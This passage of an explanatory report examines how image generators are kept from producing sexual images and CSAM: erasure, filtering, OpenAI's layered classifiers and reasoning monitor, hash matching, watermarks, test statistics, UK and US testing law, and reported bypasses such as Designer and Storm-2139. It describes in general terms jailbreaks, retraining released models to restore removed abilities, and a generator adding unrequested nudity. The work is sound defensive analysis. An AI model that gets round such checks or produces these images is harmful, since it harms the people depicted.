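Nudity is difficult to remove without damaging other pictures because a model uses much of the same knowledge of the body to draw clothed and naked people. Jing and colleagues measured this trade-off by training PromptSafe with different weights on safety. At the lowest weight, 66.5% of pictures for sexual requests were unsafe, and the score for how well pictures matched their requests was 26.33. At a much higher weight, 1% were unsafe, but the score fell to 20.34. That six-point drop is large, since the defences in their main test all scored between 24.64 and 26.30. PromptSafe's adjustable strength is meant to spare harmless requests from this loss.

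Filtering has less predictable side effects. When Creţu and colleagues removed images of children from the training data, mothers in the generated pictures looked older, and one of the models got worse at drawing playgrounds. The filter had removed many of the training images that showed playgrounds.

Both methods also remove a subject regardless of purpose, so a model that cannot draw a bare breast for pornography cannot draw one for a breast-cancer leaflet either. A provider that allows exceptions for medicine and art has a reason to leave some ability to draw nudity in the model and rely more on checks outside it.

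It is mostly unknown whether the leading companies have made that choice. OpenAI uses classifiers to reduce harmful material in the training data for Images 2.5, including sexual content involving minors. Its system card gives no figures for how much the classifiers removed or missed, and it does not mention concept erasure. OpenAI's published test results count the requests that its checks blocked, so they don't show whether the image generator could have drawn the pictures.

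### Why downloaded models are different

Anyone who has downloaded a model can retrain it on whatever the developer removed. Retraining costs far less than building a model, and the developer cannot prevent or detect it.

Better filtering would not solve this, as Creţu and colleagues showed with a Pokémon character, Sprigatito. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came out before the character did, so its training data was free of Sprigatito, as if perfectly filtered, and none of the researchers' requests produced it. After they trained the model on pictures of Sprigatito, it produced the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. They concluded that filtering gives limited protection to models a company keeps to itself and none to models it releases. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for erasure methods, including their own, which are not guaranteed to survive if someone deliberately retrains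 the model on the erased concept.

Many people don't need to retrain a model to make sexual images. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested five open models with their external filters switched off and had people judge the pictures. Sexual content appeared in 47.6% of the pictures made from sexual requests, counting even mild cases. Two of the models were community versions advertised as able to make adult content, with rates of 50% and 54%. But the highest rate, 66%, came from a standard release, FLUX.1-dev, made by the company that once supplied Grok's image generator.

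Creţu and colleagues argue that a released model is secure only if restoring the missing ability takes about as much effort as training a new model from scratch. No method they tested came close to that standard. Developers also cannot recall a model after release, so copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 remain in use even though a cleaned version of LAION-5B exists.

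## Checking requests, uploaded photographs and finished images

A chatbot's image generator runs on the provider's own computers, so the provider can add checks that users cannot remove. According to the system cards for both ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5, OpenAI checks the request, then everything sent to the image generator, and then the finished picture. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a card for Images 2.6.

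### OpenAI's checks, from request to picture

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks ChatGPT to undress her. The language model that screens prompts should refuse a request this blunt. For Images 2.0, OpenAI described the tools at this stage as text classifiers. Refusing early saves computing because the image generator has not yet run.

In thinking mode, Images 2.0 can also turn a forbidden request into an acceptable one. OpenAI trained it to do this and calls the approach "safe completions". For example, a request for a nude portrait of an actress might produce a portrait of her in an evening dress. This leaves fewer forbidden pictures for the later checks to catch, though the user may not realise that a rule affected the result.

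A request that passes the first check goes to the image system, where OpenAI uses what it calls a safety reasoning model as a monitor. The monitor checks uploads before any drawing starts, so OpenAI can reject a pornographic picture even if the user only asked for brighter colours. In an earlier letter about its video product Sora, published on US senator Jeanne Shaheen's website, OpenAI wrote that its classifiers were "particularly conservative" for uploaded images and videos. At first, it also let only some Sora users upload pictures of people.

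According to its card, Images 2.5 adds a check that analyses the photograph and the request together to find malicious edits. The monitor for Images 2.0 already received both, but OpenAI now describes the monitor as trained to reason about the intent behind a request as well as about content policies. This should help it detect nudification when neither the photograph nor the instruction breaks a rule on its own, although it still cannot tell whether the person pictured consented.

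The monitor then checks the finished picture. This is necessary even when the request was innocent, because an image generator can add nudity that nobody asked for, as Stable Diffusion did. OpenAI does not say in the card whether the monitor receives the original photograph again. Without it, the monitor could easily miss an edit that put a woman into a bikini.

Several checks protect better than one, but by less than their separate scores would lead one to expect. If two checks each missed 10% of forbidden pictures and their mistakes were unrelated, 1% would get past both. But the mistakes tend to coincide, because a case that is hard for one model is often hard for another. When OpenAI tested Images 2.0 in its ordinary mode, 3.9% of the forbidden pictures got past both the request check and the image check, compared with the 2.9% expected if the mistakes had been unrelated.

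### What Google, xAI and Microsoft disclose

Google's guidelines for Gemini and Microsoft's terms for Copilot set out what users may not make, and xAI's developer guide explains how Grok handles a request. None describes a sequence of checks the way OpenAI's cards do.

One of xAI's limits on bikini pictures applies only where such images are illegal, so enforcing it requires checking the user's location as well as the picture. Bing users received warnings for harmless requests, which showed that Microsoft was blocking automatically, but they could not tell whether the request or the finished picture had triggered the warning.

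Google gives other organisations free access to two of its detection tools, according to WeProtect's *A vital new resource in the fight against child sexual abuse material*. CSAI Match recognises known videos of child abuse, and the Content Safety API helps reviewers find images and videos that nobody has catalogued yet. This does not show how Google uses the tools in Gemini.

### How a classifier's score becomes a block

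Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for a commercial detector, describes a typical classifier. The software converts a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and then deletes the picture so that Hive does not store illegal material. The classifier uses the embedding to score each possible label between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. A picture might score 0.83 for CSAM and 0.17 for everything else.

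Someone has to choose a threshold to turn the score into a decision. A threshold of 0.8 blocks the picture that scored 0.83, while a threshold of 0.9 lets it through. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free classifier for developers that returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm. A developer who finds the flags too strict or too lax can apply a different threshold to the scores instead. The classifier also reports whether the text or the image triggered a category.

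Two measures describe how well a threshold works. Recall is the share of violating items the system catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable items it blocks. Lowering the threshold usually raises both.

Even a very good classifier can be wrong about most of what it blocks. A chatbot might receive 10 million image requests, of which 1 in 1,000 breaks the rules. If its classifier catches 99% of those 10,000 requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it will block 9,900 requests correctly and 99,900 by mistake.

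| | Violating requests | Acceptable requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9,900 | 99,900 | 109,800 |
| Allowed | 100 | 9,890,100 | 9,890,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

The check misses only 100 violating requests, but 99,900 of its 109,800 blocks are mistaken, or about 91%. Acceptable requests are so much more common that 1% of them outnumbers nearly all the violating ones. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that break the rules, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate:

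mistaken share of blocks = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*]

If one request in ten broke the rules, only about 8% of the requests blocked by the same check would be within the rules. A check can therefore look much more precise in a test made up largely of forbidden requests than it will be with ordinary users.

Suppose the company raises the threshold, which cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1% but also cuts recall to 90%. Wrongful blocks fall from 99,900 to 9,990, while misses rise from 100 to 1,000. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the misses are. A provider might accept the extra misses for cartoon nudity but not for sexual images of children.

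These rates are invented, but the scale is modest. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, so a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly block roughly 40 million of them. Most of these blocks would be a small nuisance to someone who wanted, say, a beach scene. If the company closed accounts or called the police based on the same score, it would mostly be punishing innocent people. It makes sense to block a picture at a fairly low score but require much stronger evidence, including human review, before acting against a person.

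OpenAI's monitor is a reasoning model, which works through a policy before reaching a verdict. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes OpenAI's downloadable models of this type, which handle only text. A company gives the model its own written policy and the content to check. It can read the model's reasoning and set how much reasoning the model does. If the rules on swimwear change, the company can rewrite a paragraph of the policy instead of training a classifier on thousands of new examples. But reasoning takes time and computing power, and a classifier trained for one narrow task may still be more accurate. A reasoning model also misses some violations and flags some acceptable content, so the earlier arithmetic about rare violations applies to it too.

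### Why hash matching misses new images

Hash matching does not estimate what a picture shows. It only looks up the picture's fingerprint, or hash, in a list of confirmed CSAM.

An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it would not match a resized copy to the original. Child-safety systems therefore commonly use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when the pictures look similar. One simple method shrinks a picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares, then records a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one. Two copies of the same photograph might differ in two or three of the 64 digits, while two unrelated photographs would differ in about 32. The program reports a match when the difference is small enough. Systems in real use are more elaborate, but they also need a known image to compare with.

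OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* says that the company takes its hashes from images flagged by its own child-safety team and from a library vetted by Thorn. A match is strong evidence because someone has already confirmed what the listed image shows.

Hash matching will usually miss a newly generated picture, even one that closely resembles a listed image in subject, because a hash describes the arrangement of light and dark rather than the subject. It also does little to stop nudification, because the user usually uploads an innocent photograph that nobody had reason to list. Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) includes both pictures of entirely synthetic children and altered versions of harmless photographs of real children.

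Hash matching becomes useful once someone finds a generated image and confirms that it is CSAM. The image's hash can go on a list, and any company that uses the list can block further copies. This limits how far the image spreads but does not prevent its creation.

For images that are not on a list, companies need classifiers. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it ran Thorn's classifier on uploads to find possible new CSAM. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, fewer than five commercial classifiers exist for this purpose, and most platforms that disclose using another company's classifier use Thorn's or Google's. The makers have had little reason to publish how well their products work, because the market is small, switching is expensive, and most people cannot legally possess the data.

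### OpenAI's CSAM classifier

OpenAI (2026) broke with that habit on 16 November by publishing a model card for its new classifier. A model card describes how a developer trained and tested a model and where it performs badly. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that collects reports of child sexual exploitation, helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on restricted material from past cases.

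OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). It also reported that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, which follows from the first result. For example, if the old tool flagged 100 images and 20 showed abuse, the new one would flag 52 and still find about 20, raising the share of correct flags from 20% to 38%. Human reviewers would have much less work. These figures don't measure how many abusive images both tools missed.

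Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and their results measure different things. At fal, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were new CSAM. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that also depends on the company's rules for banning people.

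The most troubling result is a racial gap in detection. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the main detection signal caught 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed almost 39% of the images tagged as Black and about 10% to 16% of the others. If the test images resemble those that people upload, abuse of Black children is roughly two and a half to four times as likely to go unnoticed.

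A lower threshold would catch more of these images but would also flag more innocent photographs of all children. Better training data would probably help more, although OpenAI depends on other organisations for it. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that competing classifiers have similar biases, but outsiders cannot check because the companies that make them do not publish such figures. Rodriguez and colleagues also caution that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance, which is what a classifier responds to.

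The classifier separately indicates whether an image may be AI-generated, which OpenAI describes as a first for a widely available tool. This could help investigators decide which cases might involve a child in immediate danger, though a generated image may still be an altered photograph of a real child.

OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations it approves. To qualify, an organisation must be able to review flagged material and report it to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes Coop, free software that handles both tasks, so a small company that lets users upload photographs could now use the classifier without first building a review system. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* urges developers to plan for such misuse from the start, even if their products are not aimed at children, especially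 if they allow uploads or image editing.

### Warnings, bans and reports

If all the checks fail, the user can save the picture, but the provider can still act against the account. OpenAI monitors its image products live and afterwards, and runs several sets of evaluations for the higher-risk categories involving minors. Reviewing activity afterwards can reveal a pattern that no single request would, such as a user trying the same edit on photographs of twenty classmates.

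OpenAI bans people who try to use its products to sexualise children, and reports all the CSAM it finds to NCMEC. US law requires online companies to report such material when they become aware of it. NCMEC passes reports to the police, who may be able to identify the user or a child in the picture, which no filter can do. But a report comes too late to prevent the image, and NCMEC's work concerns children, so it offers little to an adult whose colleague has made a fake nude of her.

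In November 2026 OpenAI added a milder response for people who try to find abusive material through ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes it as a way to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. ChatGPT shows a warning that explains the consequences, and OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. The user can still reach specialist support during the pause. Newsroom America reported that repeated attempts can lead to longer pauses, account closure or a report to the authorities. Organisations that work to prevent child abuse, including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, advised OpenAI on the approach. A warning might deter someone at an early stage, but a determined offender could switch to a downloaded model.

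A banned user can also open an account with another company. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share signals about child sexual exploitation on their platforms. This could help another company recognise someone OpenAI has already caught.

OpenAI is less clear about what happens to people who make sexual images of adults. In the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5, it mentions suspending accounts only for biological misuse, such as seeking help to make a toxin. Its usage policies forbid non-consensual intimate images, but the cards do not explain how many attempts to undress a colleague in a photograph would lead OpenAI to close a user's account.

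### Marks that show where a picture came from

OpenAI also marks the pictures that its products make, using C2PA, an industry standard for attaching a record of a file's origin. The program that makes the picture computes an exact hash of it, adds details such as the name of the tool, and signs the record with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check whether the picture or the record has changed. An exact hash suits this check because even a small alteration to the picture changes the hash.

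C2PA stores its record in the file, not in the visible picture, so a screenshot does not carry the record, and many websites remove such records when people upload pictures. OpenAI therefore adds an invisible watermark, a pattern of changes to the image that a detector can find but people cannot see. For Images 2.0, it paired a watermark with internal tools for checking whether a picture came from its products. By Images 2.5, it had adopted Google DeepMind's watermark, SynthID, in ChatGPT, in its coding tool Codex and in the service it sells to developers. A screenshot can preserve this kind of watermark, although heavy editing may weaken it. OpenAI acknowledges that there is no single solution.

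If a student's classmates are sharing a fake nude of her, a watermark could help her show her school that the picture is not a photograph. It could also show the police which company to ask for records of who made it. A watermark does not remove the copies already shared, and the picture may humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake. If the detector finds no watermark, she has learned very little, because the picture could have come from a downloaded model or lost its watermark after it was made.

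## How the safeguards are tested, and how the law limits testing

OpenAI tests its image checks by sending them requests written to produce forbidden pictures, then counting how many of those pictures would have reached a user. This works for most subjects, but a tester who finds a weakness involving CSAM has also made an illegal picture. That makes CSAM failures, the most serious kind, the hardest to measure.

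### OpenAI's results for sexual requests

In September 2026, OpenAI published test results for Sunburst and Flare, the two models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5, and for the older Images 2.0. Each hostile request could end in an acceptable picture, a block, or a forbidden picture shown to the user.

| Type of request | System | Acceptable picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
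| Sexual | Images 2.5 (Sunburst) | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Sexual | Images 2.5 (Flare) | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Sexual | Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |
| Political | Images 2.5 (Sunburst) | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Hate | Images 2.5 (Sunburst) | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Wrongdoing | Images 2.5 (Sunburst) | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Other | Images 2.5 (Sunburst) | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
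| All categories | Images 2.5 (Sunburst) | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

Sunburst, the main model, rarely turned a sexual request into something acceptable, so protection against sexual images depends heavily on the checks. They blocked about nine in ten of these requests, whereas about nine in ten political requests ended in a harmless picture. OpenAI does not explain the difference. A likely reason is that the model can often answer a hostile political request with a milder version, but has fewer ways to do so when the request is for explicit nudity.

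Those checks let through about 0.6% of the sexual requests that were either blocked or produced a forbidden picture, compared with 22% for wrongdoing. The comparison is rough because some blocked requests might have produced harmless pictures anyway.

The sexual category may also leave out some of the worst cases. OpenAI's "other" category includes compromising pictures of real people, jailbreak attempts and requests based on an image, so it could include a request to undress a colleague in a photograph. Sunburst's failure rate in that category was about three times its rate for sexual requests. OpenAI gives no separate results for sexual images of minors.

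The results also do not show how many acceptable requests the checks refused, so a system that blocked every request would score perfectly on the test. OpenAI (2025) measured such refusals for GPT-4o's image feature, but its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not report them.

### One picture against four

The fourfold fall from 2.07% to 0.52% probably reflects a difference of three pictures. OpenAI does not give the number of sexual requests, but the percentages for all three systems fit a set of 193, in which Sunburst showed one forbidden picture, Flare two and Images 2.0 four. This is an inference from the rounded percentages, and a multiple of 193, such as 386, would fit as well.

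OpenAI compared the systems with McNemar's test, which considers only the requests on which two systems had different outcomes. If Sunburst were no safer than Images 2.0, each request on which just one of them failed would be like a coin toss, since either could equally well have been the one to fail. With 193 requests, there would be at most five such cases, split four to one. The chance of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is:

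2 × (1 + 5) / 2⁵ = 0.375

If Sunburst's one failure was on a request that Images 2.0 also failed, the split is three to none and the chance is 0.25. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if that chance is below 0.05. OpenAI reports that the difference in forbidden pictures shown did not meet that threshold in any category.

The test set was too small to confirm an improvement over Images 2.0. Even if Sunburst had shown no forbidden pictures, the split would have been four to none, and the chance of a split that uneven between equally safe models would have been 0.125. Sunburst may well be safer, but OpenAI would need to test many more sexual requests to show it.

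The failure rate is also uncertain. OpenAI designed the 193 requests to be difficult, so they were not a random sample of hostile sexual requests, and it notes that its findings apply to a fixed set of requests. Even if the sample had been random, one failure would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.9% (95% confidence interval).

### Who decides that a picture is forbidden

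OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 explains more about the grading. OpenAI generated pictures from 3,112 hostile requests in the ordinary mode and graded them automatically, using the consensus of ten judgements. The grader found that 685 pictures broke the rules. The checks would have stopped 658 of them and missed 27, so 0.9% of the requests led to a forbidden picture that a user could have seen.

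Thinking mode produced so few forbidden pictures that OpenAI ran the requests again to collect more. In 6,944 attempts, the grader found 464 forbidden pictures. The checks missed 58 of these, or 12.5%, compared with 3.9% in ordinary mode. The final failure rate was 0.8%, almost the same as in ordinary mode, because the model drew fewer forbidden pictures but the checks caught a smaller share of them. Perhaps thinking mode had already avoided the pictures that were easiest to catch.

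The grader's mistakes affect all of these figures. If it wrongly accepts a forbidden picture, OpenAI does not count that picture as a failure. The risk is greatest where the grader and the checks share a weakness. For example, both might accept an edit that put a woman into a bikini. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors.

Results from different cards are also hard to compare. Images 2.0 failed on 0.9% of hostile requests in the April test and 1.64% in September. The requests or the grading may have changed, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the product got worse. The September results are also a version behind, because OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November.

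### A hundred attempts

A low failure rate for one request can still mean a high chance of failure against someone who keeps trying. If a person made 100 hostile sexual requests, and each had an independent 0.52% chance of producing a forbidden picture, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0052)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.41

That is about 41%. Because the rate is so uncertain, the answer could be anything from about 1% to 94%.

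Real attempts are not independent. Someone who sends the same request 100 times will often get the same refusal each time, while someone who learns from each refusal may do much better than the formula predicts. OpenAI's fixed set of requests does not measure the effect of that learning. OpenAI can also interrupt the attempts by suspending the account. But once one person finds a request that works, others can copy it and succeed the first time.

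The 0.52% rate also can't be applied to all 4 billion images that people make with OpenAI's products each week, because most users are not trying to make anything forbidden. If, to take a made-up figure, one image in 10,000 came from a request as hostile as those in the test, there would be 400,000 such attempts a week and about 2,000 forbidden images. OpenAI's cards do not give the real share, so nobody outside the company can work out how many sexual images get through.

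### Tests by outsiders

OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the hostile requests and ran the grader, so independent tests are a useful check on its results. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers seven models from several companies, including the image generators Nano Banana Pro, from Google, and Seedream 4.5, from ByteDance. In its tests with a set of requests called T2ISafety, Nano Banana Pro gave a safe result 52% of the time and Seedream 40%.

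These rates are far worse than OpenAI's, but the tests used different requests and scoring, so they do not show that Google's product is less safe than ChatGPT. Both generators did especially badly on violent and disturbing pictures, and the overall rates are a poor guide to how they handle nudity.

The two generators failed in different ways. Nano Banana Pro tended to change a harmful request into a milder one. Seedream tended to block a request or, if the request got past its filters, produce something highly toxic. OpenAI's system looks more like Seedream on sexual requests and more like Nano Banana Pro on political ones. A system that relies on blocking can have an excellent average and still produce very explicit pictures when it does occasionally fail.

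The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. A universal jailbreak works for many forbidden requests, so an attacker does not have to start again for each one. The safeguards were improving, though. The institute's expert testers needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours to find one in another model released six months later.

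Those times do not apply to sexual images. The testers were trying to get dangerous biological information from chat models, and the institute found that protection varied by company and type of request. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that any provider's checks will hold against a skilled person with enough time. The security company Mindgard, for example, got ChatGPT to produce nudity in 2026.

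Outside testers can try methods that a company did not think of and change their approach after each refusal. But they usually cannot see which check stopped a request, or how many ordinary users it blocks by mistake. They may also lose their accounts, because OpenAI's rules forbid getting around its safeguards. An agreement with the provider solves both problems, but gives the provider some control over who tests its product.

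### Why CSAM is different

OpenAI's usual way of testing its safeguards requires prohibited images. In the April test, the company let its image generator produce 685 of them to count how many the checks would have caught. This is merely unpleasant when the images show cartoon gore, but if a company used the same method for CSAM, its staff could be creating and possessing illegal material.

In Britain, developers could be prosecuted for generating child sexual abuse images even if they did so only to test a model's safety (PublicTechnology, *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material*, 2025). A company could therefore learn of a weakness only after someone else had used it and shared the results.

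The difficulty is much smaller for images of adults. A tester can check whether a chatbot will undress a real person by using a photograph of a consenting adult. Children cannot give that consent, and using an invented child does not help where the law counts generated images as CSAM.

### Britain's authorised testers

In November 2025, the British government proposed a legal defence for testers in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The bill already included a power to authorise tests for investigating image generators made for child abuse. The amendment replaced that power with a wider one for ministers to make regulations giving authorised people a defence to the relevant offences.

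Technology companies and child-safety charities could then run their own tests on a model before its release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. PublicTechnology named the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM online, as one possible tester.

The defence covered extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images as well as CSAM, according to the Home Office minister Lord Hanson in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025). On 27 November, he described the amendments to the House of Lords as vital protection against some of the gravest harms of the digital age (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

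Under this arrangement, a tester needs regulations that cover the work and an authorisation from the government. The amendment does not protect a well-intentioned university researcher who runs the same tests at home without permission.

The bill has since become the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which also creates an offence that could affect testers. It will be a crime to make or adapt a program or service for creating sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence was not in force when the Act received royal assent. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, the offence targets AI models optimised to create CSAM.

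An ordinary test of ChatGPT would not involve building such a model, but a test of a downloaded model might. A tester who repeated Creţu and colleagues' Pokémon experiment with CSAM would be adapting a model for the purpose the new offence covers.

The Act provides defences to this offence for people who were preventing or investigating crime, members of the security services, and people who help Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, with its online-safety work. The list does not name AI companies or the AI Security Institute. A company might argue that its tests prevent crime, but it would have to prove this after being charged. These defences apply only to making or holding the tool. Making the picture is a separate, older offence with its own defences.

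### The position in the United States

U.S. federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess CSAM. The definition includes altered pictures of identifiable children and generated pictures that an ordinary person would take for photographs of a real child.

A person charged with possession has a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. The defence does not depend on why they had the images. It suits someone who came across a picture by accident, but would not help a testing team that set out to make hundreds. Online companies also have some protection from liability when they report CSAM to NCMEC, but that protection concerns material they find on their services, not pictures their own staff deliberately produced.

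The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a proposal in Congress, would encourage developers to screen their training data for known CSAM. This could make future models safer, but it would not settle whether a company may legally test what images a finished model can generate.

### What testers do instead

Testers can measure something legal that resembles the illegal case, as Creţu and colleagues did with children wearing glasses. A developer can also test separately whether a model draws children and whether it draws adult nudity. If it does both well, the developer should assume it can combine them.

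This is a reasonable way to judge an image generator on its own, particularly one that people can download. It is less useful for a chatbot, where the main question is whether the checks would stop the picture. Two generators with the same abilities can pose very different risks if one has good checks around it and the other has none.

A company can test the check on requests without running the image generator. It sends the check a forbidden request and records whether the check blocks it, so no picture is ever created. But this method cannot show whether a request that looks innocent would produce an abusive picture.

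A company can use existing material to test a safeguard that checks images, if an organisation with lawful access holds that material. OpenAI's test of its CSAM classifier on NCMEC's past cases created no new abusive images. It also revealed the racial gap in detection, which OpenAI could hardly have found by testing with pictures of glasses.

However, past cases may not resemble what a new image generator would produce. A classifier that recognises photographs of abuse well could be poor at recognising generated images. Tech Policy Press proposed that classifier makers report performance on photographs and generated images separately. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as Britain's national database of child abuse images, to perform differently.

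Testers can combine these substitutes to cover much of the path from request to picture. But even combined, the substitutes don't show how the complete system responds to an actual attempt to make CSAM, including one by someone who adapts after each refusal.

### Whether the law should exempt testers

Supporters of an exemption argue that companies cannot fix weaknesses they are not allowed to find. People who want to make CSAM will test the same products even if it is illegal, so a ban on testing mostly stops people who would report what they found. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, told the BBC that the new measures would help make AI systems "safe at the source".

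The main objection to testing is that it can do the harm it is supposed to prevent. If a tester nudifies a photograph of a real child, the test creates a sexual image of that child, which someone could steal or leak. Using only invented children reduces the harm, but then the test does not cover nudification, one of the most common ways to misuse a photo editor. The work can also harm testers, who would face the same mental-health risks that Rodriguez and colleagues point to for investigators who see large amounts of such material.

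A broad exemption would also give anyone caught with generated CSAM the excuse that they were testing a model. Britain's approach deals with this reasonably well, because the government has to authorise the tester. But this lets ministers decide who may test, and they could favour large companies and established charities over independent researchers, who may be more willing to publish embarrassing results.

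Some campaigners told the BBC that the British measures did not go far enough. An exemption also does not require companies to test their models or to publish the results. Rodriguez and colleagues note that fear of criticism and legal liability already discourages companies from publishing how well their child-safety tools work. They argue that openness helps, citing other areas of image recognition where greater transparency reduced racial bias.

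A narrow exemption seems better than none, provided that testers first use every method that creates no illegal picture. The authorisation could require them to work with invented children wherever possible, limit who sees the results and delete the pictures promptly. It could also require them to publish failure rates, which would reveal far more about a chatbot's safety than a company's assurance that it has tested it.

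## Reported bypasses of Microsoft Designer, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok

People outside the companies have repeatedly got sexual images from products whose safeguards should have blocked them. Journalists found some of these cases, a security firm found others, and Microsoft's own staff found one that involved stolen accounts. None of the reports gives a success rate, so they don't show how often the safeguards failed.

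### The Taylor Swift images and Designer

In late January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X and other sites. One post had more than 47 million views before it came down. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced the images to 4chan, an anonymous message board, and to a channel on the messaging app Telegram. People there were using Designer, a Microsoft tool that generates images from text, to make sexual images of celebrities. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 powered Designer, according to VentureBeat, so both companies had a chance to prevent the images.

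Microsoft told 404 Media that it was investigating. It said its code of conduct banned adult and non-consensual intimate content, and that people who repeatedly tried to make such content could lose access. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft and X respond to Taylor Swift AI misuse* (2024) reports that Microsoft strengthened its filter on text prompts within days. The reports don't mention any change to checks on the generated images.

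It is less certain that Designer made the viral images. Microsoft's investigation had not been able to confirm it, according to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*. SiliconANGLE noted that other outlets had repeated the Telegram group claim without confirming it. The research firm Graphika later traced the images to a 4chan community, which helps to establish who made them but not which tool they used. There is stronger evidence that people were using Designer to make sexual images of other celebrities, which was reason enough to change Designer.

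X responded by blocking searches for Swift's name for about two days, which made the pictures harder to find there but did not remove them. Such a block would do little for a victim who isn't famous, because the people sharing her picture are unlikely to find it by searching for her name.

A Microsoft engineer, Shane Jones, had already warned about DALL·E 3. He wrote that in early December 2023 he had found a weakness that let him get past some of its guardrails, and that he had reported it. He also published a letter to OpenAI's board about the model's risks. It is unclear whether people used the same weakness in Designer in January 2024.

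In March 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Jones had also written to Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator. One of his main concerns was that the tool, by then called Copilot Designer, could add harmful content to a picture when the request was harmless. Microsoft said it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" to him. Jones said he had spent three months trying to get his concerns addressed, and he wanted an independent review of those channels.

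### Stolen access to Azure OpenAI

Microsoft also sells businesses access to OpenAI's models through a cloud product, Azure OpenAI Service. In July 2024, its security staff noticed that someone had stolen a customer's key and was bypassing the safeguards to make sexualised images of celebrities. They cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, as Microsoft recounted in May 2025. The customers had left their keys exposed on a public platform.

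Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes Storm-2139, the company's name for a group that sold this access. Some members built the tools and others sold them, often at several price levels. Buyers received instructions for making forbidden content, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. Microsoft alleges that the network made thousands of abusive images, many sexually explicit, violent or hateful. An anonymous email to the company's lawyers described a service with over 3,500 users, but Microsoft suspected that several such emails came from members trying to blame one another, so the figure is weak evidence of the service's size.

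In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let the company seize a website the group relied on. After the case became public in January 2025, people in the group's online channels posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and suspected members sent the lawyers tips about each other. Microsoft then named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. By May Microsoft alleged that six people had built the tools and ten more had used them, and was referring other people to the police.

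Almost everything public about Storm-2139 comes from Microsoft, which is suing the people it describes. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reports the same defendants and dates but attributes the account to Microsoft. Microsoft left the images and the requests out of its court filings to avoid spreading them. This protects the victims but makes the claims about the images harder for outsiders to assess.

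The stolen keys gave the users access but did not get them past the content filters. Microsoft cancelled keys and helped the affected customers improve their security, and it says it has also addressed the methods people used to get past the filters.

Microsoft attaches origin records called Content Credentials, which use the C2PA standard, to images made with its AI. In this case, the records helped investigators establish where many of the pictures came from. Microsoft could not establish whether its own tool had made the Swift images, possibly because the copies on X had lost their records.

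### Bikini edits in ChatGPT and Gemini

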